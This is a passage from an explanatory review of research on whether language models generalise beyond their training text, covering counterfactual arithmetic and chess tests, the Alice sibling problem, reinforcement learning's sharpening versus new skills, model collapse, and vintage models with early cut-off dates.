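Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied this method to 11 tasks, including two-digit addition. In ordinary base 10, a column carries when it reaches ten. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. For 45 + 38, the working is:

- **Base 10:** 5 and 8 make thirteen, which is one ten and three left over. Write 3 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 83.
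- **Base 9:** 5 and 8 make thirteen, which is one nine and four left over. Write 4 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 84.

A model that recites the familiar answer will write 83 in both cases. Some sums can't expose this, such as 12 + 34, which is 46 in either base because no column reaches nine.

A model could also fail because it misunderstood the instruction, so Wu and colleagues asked models for the number that follows a given one. In base 9, the number after 28 is 30, so a model that answers 29 is still counting in base 10.

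The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and early versions of Claude and PaLM 2. Scores were consistently lower on the altered tasks, and in arithmetic some fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models still did better than chance on most tasks. They did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. Adding up to 16 worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gap but did not close it.

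Wu and colleagues call this overfitting to the usual conditions, although they did not test for overfitting in the exact sense.

### What a drop in the score can show

Suppose a model scores 95% on a familiar task and 60% on the altered one. Let r be the share of familiar problems that it answers from recall, and g the success rate of its general procedure on everything else. If the two tasks are equally difficult, then:

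familiar score = r + (1 − r) × g

altered score = g

These scores give g = 60% and r = 87.5%. The model would be recalling most of the familiar answers, but would also have a general procedure that works 60% of the time. If the altered task is harder, the same scores could come from a model that recalls nothing and has a procedure that succeeds 95% of the time on the familiar task and 60% on the altered one. The drop alone therefore cannot show how much the model recalls, let alone that it lacks a general procedure.

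A model that could only recall answers would score about as well as guessing on the altered task, or worse. For example, it would get every base-9 sum wrong if the base-10 answer no longer applied. A score well above chance counts against pure recall, unless the model learned the altered version from its training data. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible, since people write about other number bases.

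They also accept that it is hard to make the task equally difficult in every base. Base 11 has an extra digit to handle, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases, which they interpret as an effect of memorisation. But the same pattern would also appear if GPT-4 used a general procedure in every base and familiarity made that procedure more reliable in base 10. If each column is right 99% of the time in base 10 and 80% of the time in base 9, going from two columns to four lowers accuracy from 98% to 96% in base 10, and from 64% to 41% in base 9.

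### Likely answers and reworded problems

Recall can also help a model when a task's answer is familiar. McCoy and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that models would do better when the right answer is probable text, even if a fixed rule determines it. Taking the first letters of five words is equally simple whether they spell HOUSE or HQUXE, but a model trained to predict text starts with a higher probability for HOUSE.

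Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working at length before answering, show this effect less strongly. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested an early one, OpenAI's o1. It was much less sensitive than earlier models to how common a task was, but it still did better on common tasks and when the answer was probable text.

In GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) turned school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates and varied the details. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and even the small Llama 3 8B handled those variations well. A harsher version, GSM-NoOp, adds a remark that has no bearing on the answer, for instance that some of the apples were small. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel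 Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) cites a fall of more than 60 percentage points on it. The fall can't be attributed to lost recall alone, because the extra remark also makes the problem harder by requiring the solver to decide what to ignore.

### How many sisters Alice's brother has

Nezhurina and colleagues used a much simpler problem. Alice has three brothers and six sisters, so how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers made four versions that differed only in the numbers and gave each to a model at least 30 times.

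GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had one brother and four sisters. Averaged over the four versions of the question, GPT-4o scored 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored below 40%, and several never gave a right answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), estimates that guessing would succeed about 10% of the time. It also reports that the better models reached most of their right answers through correct reasoning, and it does not conclude that the models cannot reason at all.

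As controls, the researchers kept the same family but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. Models that had failed the original problem did well on all three questions, and the large swings in accuracy mostly disappeared. The models could therefore add the numbers and count Alice as a girl. None of the controls required them to consider the family from the brother's position, so they may have gone wrong at that step. But that step is the same whatever the numbers are, so it can't explain why GPT-4's success depended on the numbers.

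These swings are good evidence that the models applied the method unreliably, but weaker evidence that they relied on recall, because all four versions are equally artificial and none is a familiar original to compare the others with.

The researchers gave reasoning models a variant about male and female friends. The table compares some of the models' scores on this variant with their scores on MATH-500, a set of advanced school mathematics problems.

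| Model | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| Llama 8B trained on R1's output | 89.1% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's output | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Models that scored high on hard mathematics could still fail an easy problem with unfamiliar wording. Even so, the larger reasoning models generally did far better than conventional ones. Across three such problems, the largest conventional models averaged below 20%, while OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% and their scores varied little. Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that those two had trained on similar problems. That explanation is less convincing for s1.1-32B, which improved after further training on a small set of worked solutions unrelated to Alice's family.

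Llama 3.1 8B originally scored close to zero on the Alice problem. After fine-tuning on examples of it, the model was nearly always right on most versions and did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it still did badly on a variant with both Alice and Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern without special training, and the researchers suspect that the published problem had leaked into its training data. This is possible, but they published the problem in May 2024 and the model came out in June, so there was little time for a leak.

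### Chess positions from common to random

Chess allows a finer comparison, because databases record which positions people have actually played. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* used 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- **Common:** opening positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- **Nearby:** positions reached by ten random legal moves from each side, and absent from the database.
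- **Random:** both kings and up to ten other pieces a side, scattered over the board.

Each model received a position in standard text notation and had to name the best move. A chess engine then measured how much the move lost in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A move that loses fewer than 10 centipawns is about as good as the engine's own choice, and one that loses far more than 100 is a blunder. The table shows how often each model's move was legal, followed by the average loss on its legal moves.

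| Model | Common | Nearby | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 37% legal, loss 54 | 18% legal, loss 394 | 4% legal, loss 749 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 86% legal, loss 36 | 72% legal, loss 325 | 32% legal, loss 535 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning (2025) | 97% legal, loss 26 | 79% legal, loss 292 | 35% legal, loss 537 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning (2025) | 100% legal, loss 9 | 100% legal, loss 70 | 88% legal, loss 186 |

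Models from other companies followed the same pattern when run with little or no reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash chose illegal moves in 0.2% of common positions and 52% of random ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2% and 72%, respectively. Its rate for random positions was still 54% after excluding answers that ran past a length limit before naming a move.

The researchers regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence, since the rules are the same in every position. Move quality is harder to interpret because the random positions may be more difficult. Even a specialist chess engine that never broke a rule had average losses ranging from 4 to 54 across the three kinds of position.

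The player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the common ones. A player in check must deal with the threat to the king, so most other moves are illegal. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 22% of the random positions with check and 0.9% of those without, so much of its remaining difficulty was with this one rule. Models that used little or no reasoning had a broader problem. Even when the player to move was not in check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 33% in nearby positions to 52% in random ones.

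The researchers also report that progress is slowing where familiar examples are scarce. They compared successive generations of models, scoring each illegal move as a loss of 1,000. In common positions, the average loss fell by about 70% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and again from GPT-4o to GPT-5. In random positions, it fell by only 9% and then 6%. But this comparison uses GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Moderate reasoning cut its loss in random positions by a further 65%, so the slowdown applies to models that answer almost immediately.

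The researchers infer from the same data that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. They divide the percentage improvement by the number of tokens GPT-5 used, and find an improvement of 22.5% per 1,000 tokens in common positions but only 3.8% in random ones. The figure for random positions was almost certain to be low, because GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens on each of them. Even perfect play, a 100% improvement, would have given only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens.

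The table shows that in random positions, GPT-5's legal moves were no better than randomly chosen ones when it used minimal reasoning. With moderate reasoning, they lost about a third as much. Almost none of these positions can have appeared in its training data, so recalling positions doesn't explain the improvement.

### Physics with different laws

Zhang tested newer models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on worlds whose laws differ from those of modern physics. A model read 10 to 12 everyday observations of a world, then had to infer its laws, restate them in a form someone else could apply, and use them to predict new cases. Each model made five attempts per world, and an attempt passed only if it passed every stage.

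| World | Law | Attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| F = mv | A push sets an object's speed, not its acceleration | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's | Heavier things fall faster, and each substance seeks its natural place | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | Every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value per second | 0 of 15 |

In the F = mv world, an object reaches full speed as soon as someone pushes it and stops when the push ends. GPT-5.5 inferred, restated and applied the law correctly in all five attempts, but failed three of them because its list of rules was repetitive or poorly organised. Gemini failed four times, which Zhang attributes to it reintroducing the real law, F = ma.

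The pass rate for Aristotle's world measures control of vocabulary as well as reasoning, because the marking was strict. Models had to avoid a list of modern terms, and mentioning a banned idea to reject it counted as using it. One of Claude's attempts lost marks for calling some bodies "denser".

In Decay World, a spring's swing shrinks by 1% per second, so a 10 cm swing falls to about 3.7 cm after 100 seconds (0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37). Of 60 numerical predictions about new cases, 37 were right. The other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size, most often because the model relied on familiar physics instead of the rule the observations supported, and assumed that energy lost 1% per second. A spring's energy depends on the square of its swing, so under that assumption the swing would still be about 6 cm after 100 seconds.

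The score of zero makes the models look worse than their individual predictions do, because each attempt included four numerical predictions and all four had to be right. If 37 in 60 predictions are right and the errors are independent, all four will be right only about 14% of the time. Zhang also has no matched test with real physical laws, so the results can't show how much performance fell. The kind of mistake the models made is the best evidence of reliance on familiar cases.

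### Whether people do any better

People also reason less well about unfamiliar content. In a well-known test that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most get this wrong. The answer is A and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule.

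Now suppose each card has a person's drink on one side and their age on the other, and the four visible sides show beer, cola, 25 and 16. The rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same as in the version with letters and numbers. Few would conclude that someone who fails that version can't reason at all, so a similar drop in a model's performance doesn't justify that conclusion either.

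People are also more willing to accept a bad argument when they believe its conclusion. Wu and colleagues found something similar in models, which judged logical arguments more accurately when the premises were true in the real world.

The altered-task studies offer little direct comparison with people. Wu and colleagues only hypothesise that people can adapt to new conditions if they have enough time. Nezhurina and colleagues say that adults, and arguably children, can easily solve the Alice problem, but they give no human scores for comparison. Zhang tested only the three models. The small pilot study by Mészáros and colleagues, described in the previous section, did test people.

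The chess researchers didn't test people either, but they cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan (2023) in which experts and novices had to spot a double check, an attack on the king by two pieces at once. Both groups were slower when letters replaced the usual piece symbols, but they still made errors less than 1% of the time. This suggests people can still apply a known rule under unfamiliar conditions if they take longer. GPT-5 also improved greatly when it used more reasoning, though it still broke the rules in about one random position in eight. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Reingold and Sheridan changed the symbols, whereas the chess researchers changed the arrangement of the pieces. A fair test would give people the same random positions and plenty of time, and the chess researchers list such a human baseline as future work.

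## Whether reinforcement learning takes a model beyond human text

GPT-5 handled random chess positions far better when it reasoned at length before moving. Developers train models to reason like this with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as central to the reasoning systems of 2024 to 2026, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The model learns from its own attempts, so current models no longer learn only from human writing. If a model can learn in this way to solve problems it could not solve after pretraining, human text need not limit what it can do.

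### Learning from checked attempts

The basic loop has three steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, for example eight.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics the program compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding it runs tests.
3. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable.

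In a common version called GRPO, the size of the adjustment depends on how each attempt compares with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often with hard problems. When the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only about 0.8% of groups of eight contain a success.

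People still supply most of the problems and the answers or tests, but they don't have to supply worked solutions. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model with a billion weights that had trained on only 4 billion tokens. They rewarded correct final answers and showed the model no worked solutions at this stage. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from about 2% to about 18%, although some runs that started from such early versions of the model did not improve.

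The method needs tasks whose answers a program can check. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that this mostly excludes open-ended helpfulness, for which developers instead use a second model trained on people's judgements.

### How often, not whether

A language model gives every string of tokens some probability, so the base model, meaning the model before any post-training, could already produce any given solution. So could a program that picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, although its chance of writing a particular 100-token solution is about one in 10⁴⁷⁰. It is therefore more useful to ask how often a model produces a right answer, and whether that is often enough to find one in a realistic number of attempts.

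Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.1%, but its pass@1,000 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Nobody knows p exactly, so testers draw n attempts, count the c right ones, and estimate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

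C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen attempts are all wrong. Testers then average the result over all problems in a set.

Which of two models scores higher can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on each attempt, while a trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model leads by 60% to 5% with one attempt, but the base model leads by almost 100% to 60% with 256.

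### The case that training only sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on competition problems not used in its reinforcement learning.

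| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably, an effect now known as sharpening, but adds no new kinds of reasoning. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the trained model solved 19 problems at least once, all of them among the 23 that the base model solved. On a sample of coding problems, the base model also solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

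Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right 0.1% of the time, and 1,024 blind guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore removed 12 of the 30 problems as too easy to guess, and read the successful solutions to the hardest ones that remained. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. These judgements are not always clear-cut, as one base-model solution that they print as correct uses the right method but makes two arithmetic errors of 100 that cancel out. Guessing is unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

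In a blog post on *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues object that the sharpening result holds only on tasks where the base model already does well given many attempts. This is fair for some of the evidence. On the MATH500 benchmark, the base model's pass@256 was already 96.2%, so training could have added at most 3.8 points. But on the problems in the table, training could have added 31 points, and the score fell instead.

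Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, also found that after reinforcement learning, models lost verified solutions to more questions than they gained. Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to how the model explores. It learns only from attempts it is already inclined to make, and attempts that stray far from these are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. A model fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning did score higher at every k.

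Even if this account is right, it doesn't establish the confinement premise, because it compares a model trained with reinforcement learning to its base model, not to the text the base model learned from. A base model that solves a genuinely new problem once in 200 attempts has already gone beyond that text, and sharpening makes it solve the problem reliably.

### The case for new skills

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that it does, reporting that prolonged training on varied tasks produced solutions the base model did not find even with many attempts.

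Researchers get more controlled evidence from tasks they build out of separate skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues first taught a model individual operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one operation to the result of another. The model learned to handle combinations it had not trained on, including chains of more than two operations. This ability carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic skills. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects.

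The model learned to combine operations only when its training problems required it. When Yuan and colleagues rewarded it only for single operations, it got better at those but could not chain them. This may explain why *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar benefit from combined problems in larger models. Each of its training problems joined two mathematics questions, and solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three questions, a model with 4 billion weights scored 69% after this training, compared with 40% after training on single questions. A model with 30 billion weights scored 78%, compared with 58%. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they don't rule out that the original models would have caught up if given many more attempts.

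The evidence that models can invent new approaches is much weaker than the evidence that they can combine skills. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught small models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards, or either way at random. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, models that knew one direction levelled off at about 50% to 60%, while models that knew both reached at least 95% because they learned which direction suited each puzzle. No model developed an approach that it had not been shown. Similarly, in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model succeeded 60% to 70% of the time when it had to write programs that combined familiar features in new ways, but its success rate was close to zero when the problem needed a qualitatively different solution.

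### Why the starting point matters

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found both sharpening and new ability in the same experiments. They pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with two to ten operations, then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. An answer counted as correct only if the working was also correct.

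On problems of up to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as the sharpening account predicts. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by as much as 42 points when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, slightly beyond the pretraining range. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or much too hard. Familiarity with a problem's setting also mattered. If a type of story, such as one about teachers and schools, made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not help the model solve problems set in it, but at 1% it helped a great deal.

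Bansal and colleagues propose another explanation for the conflicting results. In their experiments, reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Pass@32 fell only when they had first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions. But this earlier fine-tuning can't fully explain the decline that Yue and colleagues found, because their mathematics experiments also started from base models. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, which may be too few for the base model to catch up.

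*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports the clearest test so far, using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry, so 48213 becomes 78213. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. Qu then applied the same reinforcement learning to these models and to versions that had first been trained on 100 or 300 worked examples of combinations. The table shows pass@64 before and after reinforcement learning.

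| Model | No examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 18% → 48% | 89% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 50% | 63% → 99% | 99% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 7% → 32% | 53% → 97% |

Knowing the separate skills was therefore not enough. Two of the three models gained nothing without examples, most likely because they never produced a success to learn from. Gemma did succeed, but rarely. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which may be as little as one success in 21,000 attempts. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string operations, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A model that first studied worked combinations reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

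Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to start from, as Yue and colleagues argue, but its effects can spread well beyond the problems already solved. Gemma went from no successes in 9,600 attempts on the test problems to solving half of them within 64 attempts each. These experiments found several new abilities, if a new ability means solving, within a practical number of attempts, a kind of problem that was previously out of reach. No experiment could find one if it had to start from a probability of exactly zero, because no string has that probability.

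The boundary can also move more than once. Zhang and colleagues recommend retesting a model as it improves and choosing new training problems that it solves only occasionally. Nobody has shown how far this process can go. The best evidence for new abilities comes from artificial tasks and small models, while the evidence for sharpening comes from ordinary benchmarks, where pretraining probably covered much of the material.

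### Whether self-training makes models worse

A different worry is that a model trained on its own output will degrade, an effect known as model collapse. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises the best-known study, in which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of models on text or other data produced by the previous generation. Errors accumulated at first, and rare events later disappeared.

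Sampling alone can make a model lose rare events. Suppose a word makes up 0.1% of a model's output, and the next model learns word frequencies from a sample of 1,000 words. The sample has a 37% chance of missing the word. If it does, and the new model copies the sample's frequencies exactly, that model will never produce the word, and neither will any later generation trained only on its output. Keeping human text in the training data prevents this by reintroducing the word in each generation. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes this as a common remedy.

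Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* reports on a mathematical analysis by Hector Zenil, which concludes that a statistical model cannot keep improving without outside input. A compiler or proof checker can provide that input by showing which of the model's attempts were right, information that the model's output lacked. The analysis therefore doesn't support the article's conclusion that models will always need new text from people.

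Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 20% of the time. If it trains on all its answers, 80% of its new training data is wrong, but if a reliable program first discards the wrong answers, all the remaining data is right. An unreliable check is much less useful, especially on hard problems. A check that passes every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones would leave data that is 83% right. If the model were right only 1% of the time, just 17% of the data would be right after the same check.

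*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a simple statistical model. Checking the synthetic data prevents collapse and brings early improvements, but in the long run the model converges on the knowledge built into the checker. Unless the checker is perfect, the gains level off and may reverse. The check also has to be independent of the model's own judgement. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* found that the results of compiling or running code track its correctness, whereas a model's review of its own code does not.

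Even a perfect check for correctness does not preserve variety. Reinforcement learning can reward one good solution so often that the model stops producing others, including the unusual ones that some problems need. The fall in pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9% may be an example. It resembles the loss of rare events in model collapse, even though the training rewarded only right answers.

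## Models with early cut-off dates and new results in mathematics

Even a newly worded question may resemble something in a commercial model's training text. Two kinds of test are designed to ensure that the text at least does not contain the answer. One uses a model whose training text ends before anyone knew the answer, and the other uses an unsolved problem.

### The Einstein test

At the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training an AI system on human knowledge up to 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) quotes him as saying that success would amount to artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with all human cognitive abilities. According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează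 când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), he thinks today's systems only solve existing problems and don't generate hypotheses of the calibre of general relativity.

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposed a similar procedure. A system would receive the knowledge available before a breakthrough, such as special relativity in 1905, and try to solve the problems that led to it. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind claims that language models cannot make the leap to a new theory's starting assumptions, as summarised in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. Such a test could check this claim.

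The cut-off date determines how much of the discovery is left to make. By 1911, Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that someone in a small closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration, which became the starting point for general relativity. A model with Hassabis's cut-off would therefore start with part of Einstein's work already done. The developer Michael Hla has trained a model with an earlier cut-off, *GPT-1905*. According to its description, the model's knowledge includes Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons, but not special relativity.

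The wording of the question also matters. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* that AI systems for physics lack the critical skill of posing the right questions or finding the principles that guide a new theory. Testers who ask a model to reconcile gravity with special relativity have already used hindsight to choose the puzzle that mattered.

Testers also know the answer, whereas Einstein did not. If a model wrote 10,000 theories of gravity, including general relativity, the testers could pick it out at once, but a physicist in 1911 would have had little evidence for choosing between them. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) recounts that general relativity explained a known discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds per century. Astronomers did not check its prediction that the Sun bends starlight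 by twice the Newtonian amount until the eclipse of 1919. A stricter test would require the model to choose its own best theory and derive predictions from it.

### Disguising the history of science

Testing a modern model on history with the names removed would avoid the expense of training a model from scratch. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tried this with an OpenAI model with 20 billion weights. Each question described two competing explanations and asked which was the reinterpretation, the one that revised the existing description of the world.

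Three pairs came from the history of science. In one, distant exploding stars looked fainter than expected, either because dark energy is speeding up the expansion of the universe or because grey dust was dimming their light. The researchers made two more pairs as controls. They asked about each pair 12 times under each of three conditions. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Pair of explanations | Names shown | Names hidden | Names and fit statistics hidden |
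|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed pairs | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Supplying the fit statistics, which describe how well each explanation matches the data, made little difference. The researchers conclude that the model behaves as though it is recalling rather than judging on these episodes, but they do not claim that this holds for others.

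The constructed pairs complicate that conclusion. The model can't have been recalling what historians wrote about them, because they are not episodes from history, yet showing the names raised its accuracy from 25% to 83%. Names carry meaning as well as prompting recall. A reader who sees "dust" knows that it absorbs light and collects unevenly, which "variable A" doesn't convey. Hiding the names may therefore have removed information that the model needed to judge the pairs.

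The 60 trials are also weaker evidence than 60 independent tests would be, because the model answered each question 12 times. The relativity pair accounts for much of the score when names were hidden. Without it, the model was right in 17 of 48 trials, or 35%.

Relativity stayed at 100% because its characteristic formula, 1/√(1 − v²), is recognisable whatever the letters stand for. The disguise therefore failed on the discovery that gives the Einstein test its name. A more reliable way to remove the answer is to train a model only on text from before the discovery.

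### A model trained on text from before 1931

Researchers call models with early cut-off dates vintage models, a phrase that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, credit to the AI researcher Owain Evans. In April 2026 they released talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court rulings. They chose the end of 1930 as the cut-off because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States.

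One of their tests was whether vintage models could write programs in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991. They used HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and put several randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. They scored the models with pass@100, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts succeeds.

The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, which contains a lot of code, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small edit of an example in the prompt.

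The best of these solutions reversed a cipher. The prompt contained a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "hfy", and the model had to write the function that undoes this. It copied the first function and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

With 100 tries, a model might succeed by luck. The line of code has about 77 characters, each of which could change to any of 94 others, giving about 7,200 possible single-character changes. A hundred random changes would include the right one only about 1.4% of the time. But a model's changes are not random, and swapping plus for minus is one of the more obvious changes to a line of arithmetic. Counting how many of the 100 tries succeeded, and how often the model made the same swap when the task did not call for it,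 would distinguish understanding from a lucky edit.

People wrote about ciphers and subtraction long before 1931, so the idea of undoing a step was available in the training text. But the text should not have contained Python, which put the prompt outside the training distribution. The model still solved some of the problems. This counts against the strictest form of the confinement premise, that a model cannot succeed at all outside its training distribution, although the successes were too simple to show how far such a model can go.

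### How old text limits a model

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation as talkie, but on text from the modern web. The twin did about as well as talkie on language understanding and numeracy, and better on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

Poor transcription probably accounts for some of what remained. Software makes many mistakes when it reads old print from scanned pages. In controlled experiments, a model trained on text from conventional scanning software got only 30% of the benefit it would have got from human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%. More recent AI transcription makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which a model with an early cut-off date should not see in training.

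Two other vintage models have cut-offs closer to Einstein's discoveries. Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion weights and was trained on text up to 1900. TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Language Model from 1913*, has 7.24 billion weights. Its training made about 2.6 passes through 54 billion tokens, almost 98% of them from books in Harvard's library.

The table compares these models with two modern ones. The ARC tests consist of school science questions, and the HellaSwag task is to choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

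| Model | Weights | Latest training text | ARC, easy questions | ARC, hard questions | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

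On the harder science questions, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing, and TypewriterLM did only slightly better than guessing. talkie needed more than eight times as many weights as GPT-2 XL to reach a similar HellaSwag score.

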